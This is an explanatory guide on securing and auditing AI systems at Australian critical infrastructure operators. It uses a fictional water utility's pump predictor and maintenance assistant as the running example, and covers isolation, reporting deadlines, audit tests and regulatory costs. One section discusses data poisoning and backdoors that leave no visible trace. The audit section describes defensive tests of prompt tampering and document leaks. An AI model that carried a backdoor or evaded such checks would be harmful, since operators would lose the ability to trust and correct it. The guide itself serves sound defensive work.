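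The duty may be less absolute than these summaries suggest. The March draft from the Department of Home Affairs told operators only to "consider whether" they needed the three-month capability, so far as was reasonably practicable. The Department later said in its *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Security of Critical Infrastructure* that the substance of these measures had not changed. HWL Ebsworth's *Uncrimping the CIRMP* also says operators may use other effective measures instead of the listed steps. If old equipment makes it impossible to separate the networks, the operator must describe the reasonable steps it has taken to reduce the risk. An operator should plan to have the three-month capability, and check section 8C in the compiled Rules before relying on the less strict reading.

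The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, goes further and advises operators to be able to disconnect vital systems from all other networks. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the target is again three months of isolation, and that the Directorate has no power to enforce it. Heidi Hutchison, a senior official there, told iTnews that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that a three-month target makes it plan properly.

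The Directorate suggests disconnecting in stages, with the trigger for each stage decided in advance. In its example, a fictional electricity company first blocks remote workers from the plant network, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts the links between business and plant systems, then the less important links to other companies' plants, and finally isolates the plant completely. Operators should test all their vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss things they share, such as login services, storage or a common clock. If a plant sets its clocks from the office network, its log timestamps would gradually become inaccurate after disconnection.

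Full isolation would cut off the example utility's predictor, so staff would have to check the pumps manually for three months. Checking forty pumps once a month, for half an hour each, would take 60 hours over that period, which a prepared maintenance team could manage. If the utility decided that it could not run the pumps safely without the predictor, it would need a copy inside the plant that worked without the internet or the office login system, which would rule out a model that runs only in a supplier's cloud.

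Isolation does little to stop an insider who works at the plant. It may even help one, because staff have to carry files in on USB drives, and the Directorate warns that the computers that scan those drives may not be getting updates.

### Reporting deadlines

The deadlines generally run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so someone should track them from the first alert. The Australian deadlines come from the Australian Signals Directorate and CISC's *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* and *Mandatory Cyber Incident Reporting*.

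| Rules | What an operator must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, critical incident | Material disruption to essential goods or services | 12 hours, and in writing within 84 hours of a phone report |
| Australia, other incident | An actual or likely effect on the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality | 72 hours, and in writing within 48 hours of a phone report |
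| EU, NIS2 | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month after the notification |
| EU, Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Significant disruption to an essential service | First notice in 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month where relevant |
| UK, Network and Information Systems Regulations | A significant impact on an essential service | 72 hours |
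| North American electricity, CIP-008 | An incident that compromised or disrupted a grid control system | One hour after the company determines that it is reportable |

The example utility found the raised threshold after about seven hours, and no pump had failed. The incident is not critical under the Australian rules because customers still had water. The utility probably has to report it within 72 hours if the change was likely to affect the reliability of the water system. If a pump had failed without warning and a town had lost its supply, the utility would have had 12 hours to report it. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the proposed Australian definition that mentions AI would keep the existing reporting thresholds.

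Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, the provider of a high-risk system must also generally report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the cause. An operator that bought the system must inform the provider immediately.

Under NIS2, an operator must state in its early warning, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The operator will often not know after 24 hours, but it can correct the report later.

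### Tampering or ordinary error

The quickest check is to compare the live system with the approved version. A mismatch means that either something changed outside the normal procedure or a release failed. If they match, investigators run the same inputs through a clean copy of the approved version on a separate computer. The pump predictor should always give the same output for the same inputs, so a different result from the clean copy suggests a problem elsewhere in the live system, such as in the software that prepares the readings.

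The maintenance assistant's answers vary, so investigators have to ask it and a clean copy the same question many times. If the live assistant omits a warning from 12 of 40 answers and the clean copy omits it from one of 40, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If the clean copy makes the same mistake, the cause is in the approved version or its inputs. A broken sensor usually shows up in the raw readings. Drift tends to develop gradually and affect many pumps, while tampering often starts with a particular change and affects one type of pump or one kind of question. An honest mistake in an update can look the same, so this pattern doesn't prove tampering.

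It is harder to judge whether missed failures are suspicious when there are few failures to examine. Suppose the predictor normally misses 10% of failures. A single miss is almost no evidence of misuse. Missing at least three out of four failures on the same type of pump is suspicious, because it would happen by chance only about once in 270 times. But if investigators found that pattern by searching through ten types of pump, each with four failures, the probability of finding at least one such result by chance is nearly 4%. They should test the suspicion on failures they have not yet examined.

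Sometimes the evidence cannot show whether a model was sabotaged. If 40 training records from the weeks before a failure are labelled "healthy", a saboteur may have relabelled them or a contractor may have misunderstood the instructions, and the records would look the same either way. Backdoors may leave nothing visible in the weights, and audits of fine-tuned models miss many of them. A supplier may also have replaced a hosted model without keeping a copy of the old one, so investigators cannot test it.

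The utility can still make the model safe without knowing the cause. It removes the doubtful data, retrains from a trusted version and reports the cause as unknown. Disciplining someone requires evidence about that person, such as an attempt to delete logs, a false reason on an access request or messages that show intent. If there is none, the utility restores the engineer's access and has a second person check their changes for a few months. It also fixes whatever allowed one account to change the threshold alone.

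## Auditing whether the controls work

Many operators learn that a control has failed only when an incident exposes it. An audit can find the failure sooner if the assessor tests the controls as well as reading about them. The tests are mostly the same whether the assessor is an employee, a neighbouring utility's auditor or an outside firm.

### What to ask for and what to try

| Right | Evidence to ask for | Sample | Test |
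|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Release log, approvals, model registry | Ten production changes, plus every urgent one | Trace each change back to another person's approval of the same file. Compare every live model's hash with the registry. |
| Fine-tune | Source records, data approvals, training code | The version in service and one older version | Rebuild each version from the recorded data and code, then compare its outputs with the original's. |
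| Set prompts | The approved text and the full text that reaches the model | Every high-ranked prompt, plus the text in use on ten random dates | Compare the texts. Try a harmless change without approval. |
| Connect | Permissions exported from each connected system | Every account that can write, plus ten that can only read | Ask the assistant for a document the tester may not see. Ask the agent for an action the tester may not take. |
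| Administer data stores | Access lists, deletion records, departure records | The last five people to leave a privileged role | Try their old keys. Delete a dummy record and look for the deletion in the outside archive. |

The assessor should choose which changes to sample and watch someone export the records from the live system, because staff who choose the sample will probably pick tidy ones. Tracing changes from the release log back to the approvals can reveal changes that nobody approved, which an assessor who starts from the approvals would miss.

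A sample of ten changes is enough to expose a control that fails often, but it can easily miss an occasional failure. Suppose six of the example utility's 60 two-approval actions in a year had no approval. A random sample of ten would miss all six about 32% of the time. Software can match all 60 actions to approval records in seconds, so the assessor can read ten of them closely and judge whether the approver understood the change.

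For the harmless change, a platform engineer tries to add a blank line to the assistant's prompt without approval, and the platform should reject it. The engineer then writes the line directly into the prompt store of a standby copy. The signature check should stop that copy from starting, and two people should receive an alert. The operations manager agrees to the test in writing beforehand, but the analysts on duty do not know about it. The assessor never runs this test on the live pump predictor, where a mistake could silence real warnings.

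Testing a departed worker's keys is harder because the utility may no longer have them. The notebooks it copied before the person left are a good place to look. An identity administrator first uses a valid test key to make a harmless request, such as asking for the account name, and then tries the same request with each old key. Without the test key, a mistyped address would make every old key appear revoked. For keys nobody can find, the assessor has to rely on the service's own list of revoked keys and its record of when each key was last used.

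To test document permissions, the assessor plants a restricted document containing an invented fact, such as a maintenance code name for a pump that does not exist. A tester without permission to read the document then asks the assistant about the fact in several ways. A correct answer proves a leak because the fact appears nowhere else. Using an invented fact also means the test exposes no real secret.

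### What a policy or certificate proves

A written policy shows what managers decided and gives the assessor a standard to test against, but it is weak evidence of what people can actually do. At the example utility, 46 people could change the safety procedures, although the organisation chart suggested that only two could.

A certificate is better evidence because it requires an audit by someone outside the organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar one for managing AI. Certification auditors check that the organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. A certificate is therefore a reasonable sign that someone will follow up when a control fails.

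But both standards let the organisation choose many of its controls based on its own risk assessment. A utility could hold both certificates and still let one engineer change an alarm threshold alone, if its managers had considered that risk and accepted it. The certificate may also cover the head office but not the plant. The assessor should ask for the scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the organisation chose and its reasons for omitting others. Even a well-scoped certificate is based on samples from particular dates, so it doesn't cover later changes, such as an edit to a prompt.

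The difference has legal consequences in Australia. The Department of Home Affairs' March draft of the enhanced rules listed five security frameworks that an operator could follow. It set a minimum maturity or security level for three of them, but not for ISO/IEC 27001. An operator could therefore meet the framework requirement through ISO/IEC 27001 and still fail several of the tests above.

The electricity network operator Essential Energy argues in *Proposed amendments to the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program Rules* (2026) that combined maturity scores work best for setting a minimum and are less useful for measuring risk once an operator has passed it. This seems right, since a good average can hide one badly protected control system.

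Certificates may become more important for suppliers. According to the law firm Mallesons' *SOCI Act update* (2026), the government proposes to let operators rely on a major supplier's certificate as evidence if it is current, relevant and appropriately scoped. An AI vendor's certificate would need to cover the team and systems that can change the utility's model.

### An audit of the example utility

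An assessor from a neighbouring utility spends eight days testing the example utility's controls. The platform rejects the blank line, and the direct change to the standby prompt raises an alert within four minutes. The agent refuses a stores clerk's request to postpone a repair. Six other results need attention.

| Finding | What could follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's standby server holds a version that the reliability engineers withdrew because it missed bearing failures. | If the main server fails, 40 pumps lose reliable warnings and nobody notices. | High |
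| One reliability engineer approved six of nine predictor changes within a minute, without opening the test results. | A data engineer could get a harmful change approved. | High |
| A labelling contractor's key still works four months after the contract ended. | Someone could submit false training data, but the maintenance supervisor checks the data before training. | Medium |
| Three of the 60 two-approval actions have no matching approval. | Two had the wrong request number. In the third, someone used an emergency account to widen the agent's access, and nobody reviewed it. The agent's daily cap still applied. | Medium |
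| The assistant withholds the planted document's contents but shows its title. | A user learns that the document exists. | Low |
| The access policy names a manager who has left. | Staff lose a few minutes finding the right person. | Low |

A finding is graded high if one dishonest person or one ordinary breakdown could lead to injury or lost supply. It is graded medium if at least one other working control protects against that harm, and low if the assessor sees no realistic route to serious harm. The utility has a week to fix a high finding or switch to manual checks, and 60 days to fix a medium one.

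Grading findings by consequence keeps the easy ones from drawing attention away from the important ones. An assessor who only read documents would have found the outdated name in the policy and probably missed the standby server. The automatic comparison had missed the server because it covered only those in use.

The utility loads the approved predictor onto the standby server the same day and adds all standby systems to the comparison. The assessor closes the finding only after the utility has switched to the standby server in a planned test and the predictor has given the right warnings.

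The quick approvals take longer to fix. The engineer explains that most requests arrived during shift handovers, so the utility moves them to a quieter time. A month later, the assessor requests approval for a version whose test results show missed failures, to see whether the engineer rejects it. The platform is set to block this version from release whatever the engineer decides.

The assessor also compares the operator's official list of critical workers with the systems' access lists. This can reveal privileged engineers missing from the official list and people on it whose access does not justify a background check. Australia's electrical union, the ETU (2026), accepts background checks for critical workers but says operators of electricity assets do not define "critical worker" rigorously enough.

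### A few useful measures

Between audits, managers need a few figures that show whether the controls are getting worse. People can distort any of these figures, sometimes without meaning to.

| Measure | Definition | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched actions | Privileged AI actions that another person approved beforehand, as a share of all privileged AI actions in the systems' logs | Approve vague requests that fit almost anything, or stop logging awkward actions |
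| Time to remove access | Time from the end of a person's authority until their last account, key or session stops working | Start the clock when human resources tells IT, or count only the main account |
| Configuration match | Live and standby items identical to the approved version, as a share of all such items | Approve whatever is running just before the check |
| Test changes caught | Unannounced harmless changes that staff report within an hour, as a share of all such tests | Warn the staff, or choose easy tests |
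| Unused rights | Privileged rights that nobody has used for 90 days, as a share of all privileged rights | Use each right once a quarter to keep it |

The definition of matched actions has to specify which actions count. Many routine tasks at the example utility need only one person, so the utility calculates the share for the 60 actions that require two approvals. Of these, 57 (95%) matched, which is a high share, but what happened in the other three cases matters more.

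Managers should check the slowest access removal as well as the average. If nine people lose all access within five minutes and a tenth person keeps a working key for 40 days, the median is at most five minutes and the mean is about four days. Neither figure shows the 40-day delay. When the utility dismisses someone, access should end before the dismissal meeting starts, so the removal time should be zero or less.

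Managers should report the five measures separately and not tie bonuses to them. An engineer who loses money for reporting a mismatch has a reason to approve the faulty version so that the mismatch disappears.

### Who checks the auditor

The example utility's internal auditor can read every prompt, approval and log, and probably knows more about the weak controls than anyone else. The auditor's account is read-only, but it would still be very useful to a thief. The auditor therefore uses a named account and a physical security key, and gets access for one audit at a time. The chair of the board's audit committee approves the access, because the managers under audit should not decide what the auditor may see.

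The outside archive records everything the auditor opens. Twice a year, the neighbouring utility's auditor compares this record with the audit plan and asks about anything unrelated to the plan. The working papers also need protection, since their access lists and failed tests would show an attacker who has access and which controls failed. The utility encrypts the papers and keeps live keys out of them. When an audit ends, an identity administrator deletes the test accounts, and the auditor confirms that they no longer work.

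Because even an honest auditor can be careless, the committee asks the neighbouring auditor each year to repeat five tests without seeing the original results. It can also have someone plant a known fault in a test copy, such as a change approved by the person who proposed it, and see whether the internal auditor finds it.

The checking has to stop somewhere, and it can reasonably stop with the neighbouring auditor, who cannot change the utility's systems and gains nothing from a favourable result. If the two auditors become close friends or have worked together for years, the committee should find someone else.

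### The proposal for mandatory independent assurance

Australian operators currently assess their own risk management programs, and their boards approve an annual report to the government. The regulator audits some operators but cannot cover all of them in each reporting cycle. The Department of Home Affairs therefore proposes an independent review at least every three years to check whether the program is well designed and works in practice.

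The reviewer would have to be independent of the people who design and run the program. For riskier assets, the government could exclude anyone who had recently advised the operator on the program. Lower-risk operators could use an internal auditor who met the independence requirement. The report would go to the board and the regulator. The operator would pay for the review and would have to prepare a plan to fix any material deficiency.

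This would improve on self-assessment, but the proposal covers the whole program and has no specific AI tests. A reviewer could assess cyber security, vetting and physical security without comparing any live prompt with its approved version. Much depends on the standards for reviewers, which the Department would set later through Rules or guidance. In the meantime, operators can write the tests they want into the contract.

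A related proposal would let the regulator use operators' annual reports as evidence in penalty proceedings. Mallesons points out that the current restriction on such use was meant to encourage openness. The Department replies that disclosing a problem would not automatically lead to enforcement, and that cooperating and fixing the problem promptly would still count in the operator's favour. Even so, some operators may choose a narrow audit to avoid finding anything they would have to report. A clear promise of leniency for problems that operators find and fix themselves would reduce that temptation.

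Consultation has closed, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to streamline and modernise the Security of Critical* (2026), but independent assurance is still a proposal.

### What the enhanced rules are expected to cost

The government's impact analysis, published by the Office of Impact Analysis, gives a central estimate of A$57.5 million a year for the cost to business of the enhanced rules already in force. The analysts took the 2022 estimate for the original rules in the same asset classes, A$574.5 million a year, and assumed the new rules would add 10%, rather than adding up the cost of each duty. Assuming 5% or 15% instead gives A$28.7 million or A$86.2 million.

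The central figure may be too low. It works out to about $92,000 for each of the 627 program records, while the lowest annual costs that organisations reported for the analysis's five categories add up to $715,000. The comparison is rough, because one company can hold several records, and some submissions came from large companies or included work that the rules might not require. Still, the gap is wide enough that an operator should estimate its own costs.

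| Category | Reported upfront cost per organisation | Reported annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards | $50,000–$500,000 | $60,000–$150,000 |
| Cyber | $500,000–$120 million | $100,000–$4 million |
| Supply chain | $360,000–$11.6 million | $50,000–$2 million |
| Personnel | $25,000–$1.3 million | $5,000–$750,000 |
| Physical | $2 million–$3 million | $500,000–$2 million |

Personnel measures cost much less than cyber security, but the burden varies by sector. The analysis rates it as high in transport, which relies heavily on contractors; medium to high in energy; medium in water; and low to medium in communications, which has fewer critical workers. The national estimate includes administering background checks but excludes charges paid to government, presumably AusCheck's fees.

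The analysts did not put a total value on the benefits, because nobody can observe the incidents that the rules prevent. Instead, they calculated how many disruptions the rules would have to prevent to pay for themselves. At the central cost estimate, the rules would break even by preventing either one moderate electricity disruption ($850 million) every 14.8 years or one severe water disruption ($4.1 billion) every 71.3 years. A typical broadcasting or domain-name disruption costs only $3.8 million, so preventing one a year would cover a small fraction of the cost.

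These thresholds seem achievable across nine asset classes, but the analysis does not estimate how often such disruptions happen or how many the rules would prevent. If the true cost were three times higher, the rules would have to prevent a moderate electricity disruption about every five years. The Department of Home Affairs nevertheless says the analysis concluded that the benefits outweigh the costs, but a break-even calculation cannot show that. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Addendum* (2026) notes that the office does not formally assess documents of this kind, though it commented favourably on the analysts' approach.

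### Industry's objections and the department's replies

Most objections from industry concerned the deadline. The Business Council of Australia's *Enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program Rules under the SOCI* (2026) warned that requiring everything by 30 June 2028 would become a "rush to failure". The Business Council wanted another 12 to 18 months for lower risks. The Clean Energy Council's *Consultation on enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP) Rules* (2026) objected that an 18-month period would force many companies to do most of the work in one financial year.

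The Department gave operators 24 months for most duties and said the worsening security environment ruled out a longer period. The deadline is 10 June 2028, 20 days earlier than the date the Business Council called unrealistic. Operators gained time mainly because the rules began sooner than the Clean Energy Council had expected.

The Clean Energy Council said that electricity customers would bear the cost and that the burden might deter small renewable developers. The Department replied that it was working with price regulators, and that operators could use alternative safeguards where old equipment made a control impractical. Working with price regulators helps regulated networks more than companies in competitive markets. The impact analysis acknowledges that fuel suppliers may be unable to raise prices, and that rail freight companies may face costs that their road competitors avoid.

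The Business Council also criticised AusCheck, saying that the expected six-week wait was too long for normal hiring and that a check covers only one moment and leaves out behaviour. The Department clarified that operators may assess a worker's suitability themselves while a check is pending, and said AusCheck finishes more than 90% of checks involving a disclosable court outcome within 40 business days. A single check does miss behaviour and later changes, but the rules also require continuing assessment.

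The shortage of skilled people is harder to address, because more time and guidance help only if someone is available to do the work. The Australian Logistics Council's *Enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP) Rules* (2026) pointed to scarce cyber security and engineering staff in freight. According to Mondaq, an independent review of the Act also identified a lack of specialists and a need to support smaller operators.

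### What a small operator should do first

Small operators may pay less in total but more in proportion to their size, because writing a program or preparing for an audit costs about as much for 20 employees as for 200. They may also struggle to find a qualified reviewer nearby. They should begin with inexpensive work that removes the most dangerous access.

| When | What to do | How to check it |
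|---|---|---|
| First day | List everyone who can change each AI system. Remove leavers, shared logins and rights that nobody needs. | Try an old login or key. |
| First week | Save the approved prompts, settings and model files where the people who change them cannot alter the copies. Compare them with the live versions every week. | Add a blank line to a test copy and see whether the comparison finds it. |
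| First month | Require a second person's approval for any change that could injure someone or hide a fault. Send the logs to an outside archive. | Try a change with one approval, then look for the attempt in the archive. |
| First quarter | Exchange auditors with a neighbouring operator for two days. | Ask the visitor to repeat the three earlier checks. |

Removing access comes first because it usually needs no new software and works against both dishonest staff and stolen accounts. Software that analyses staff behaviour can wait, and so can a certificate unless a customer or regulator demands one. An Australian operator under the enhanced rules should also register with AusCheck well before June 2028, because it must register before it can submit anyone for a check.
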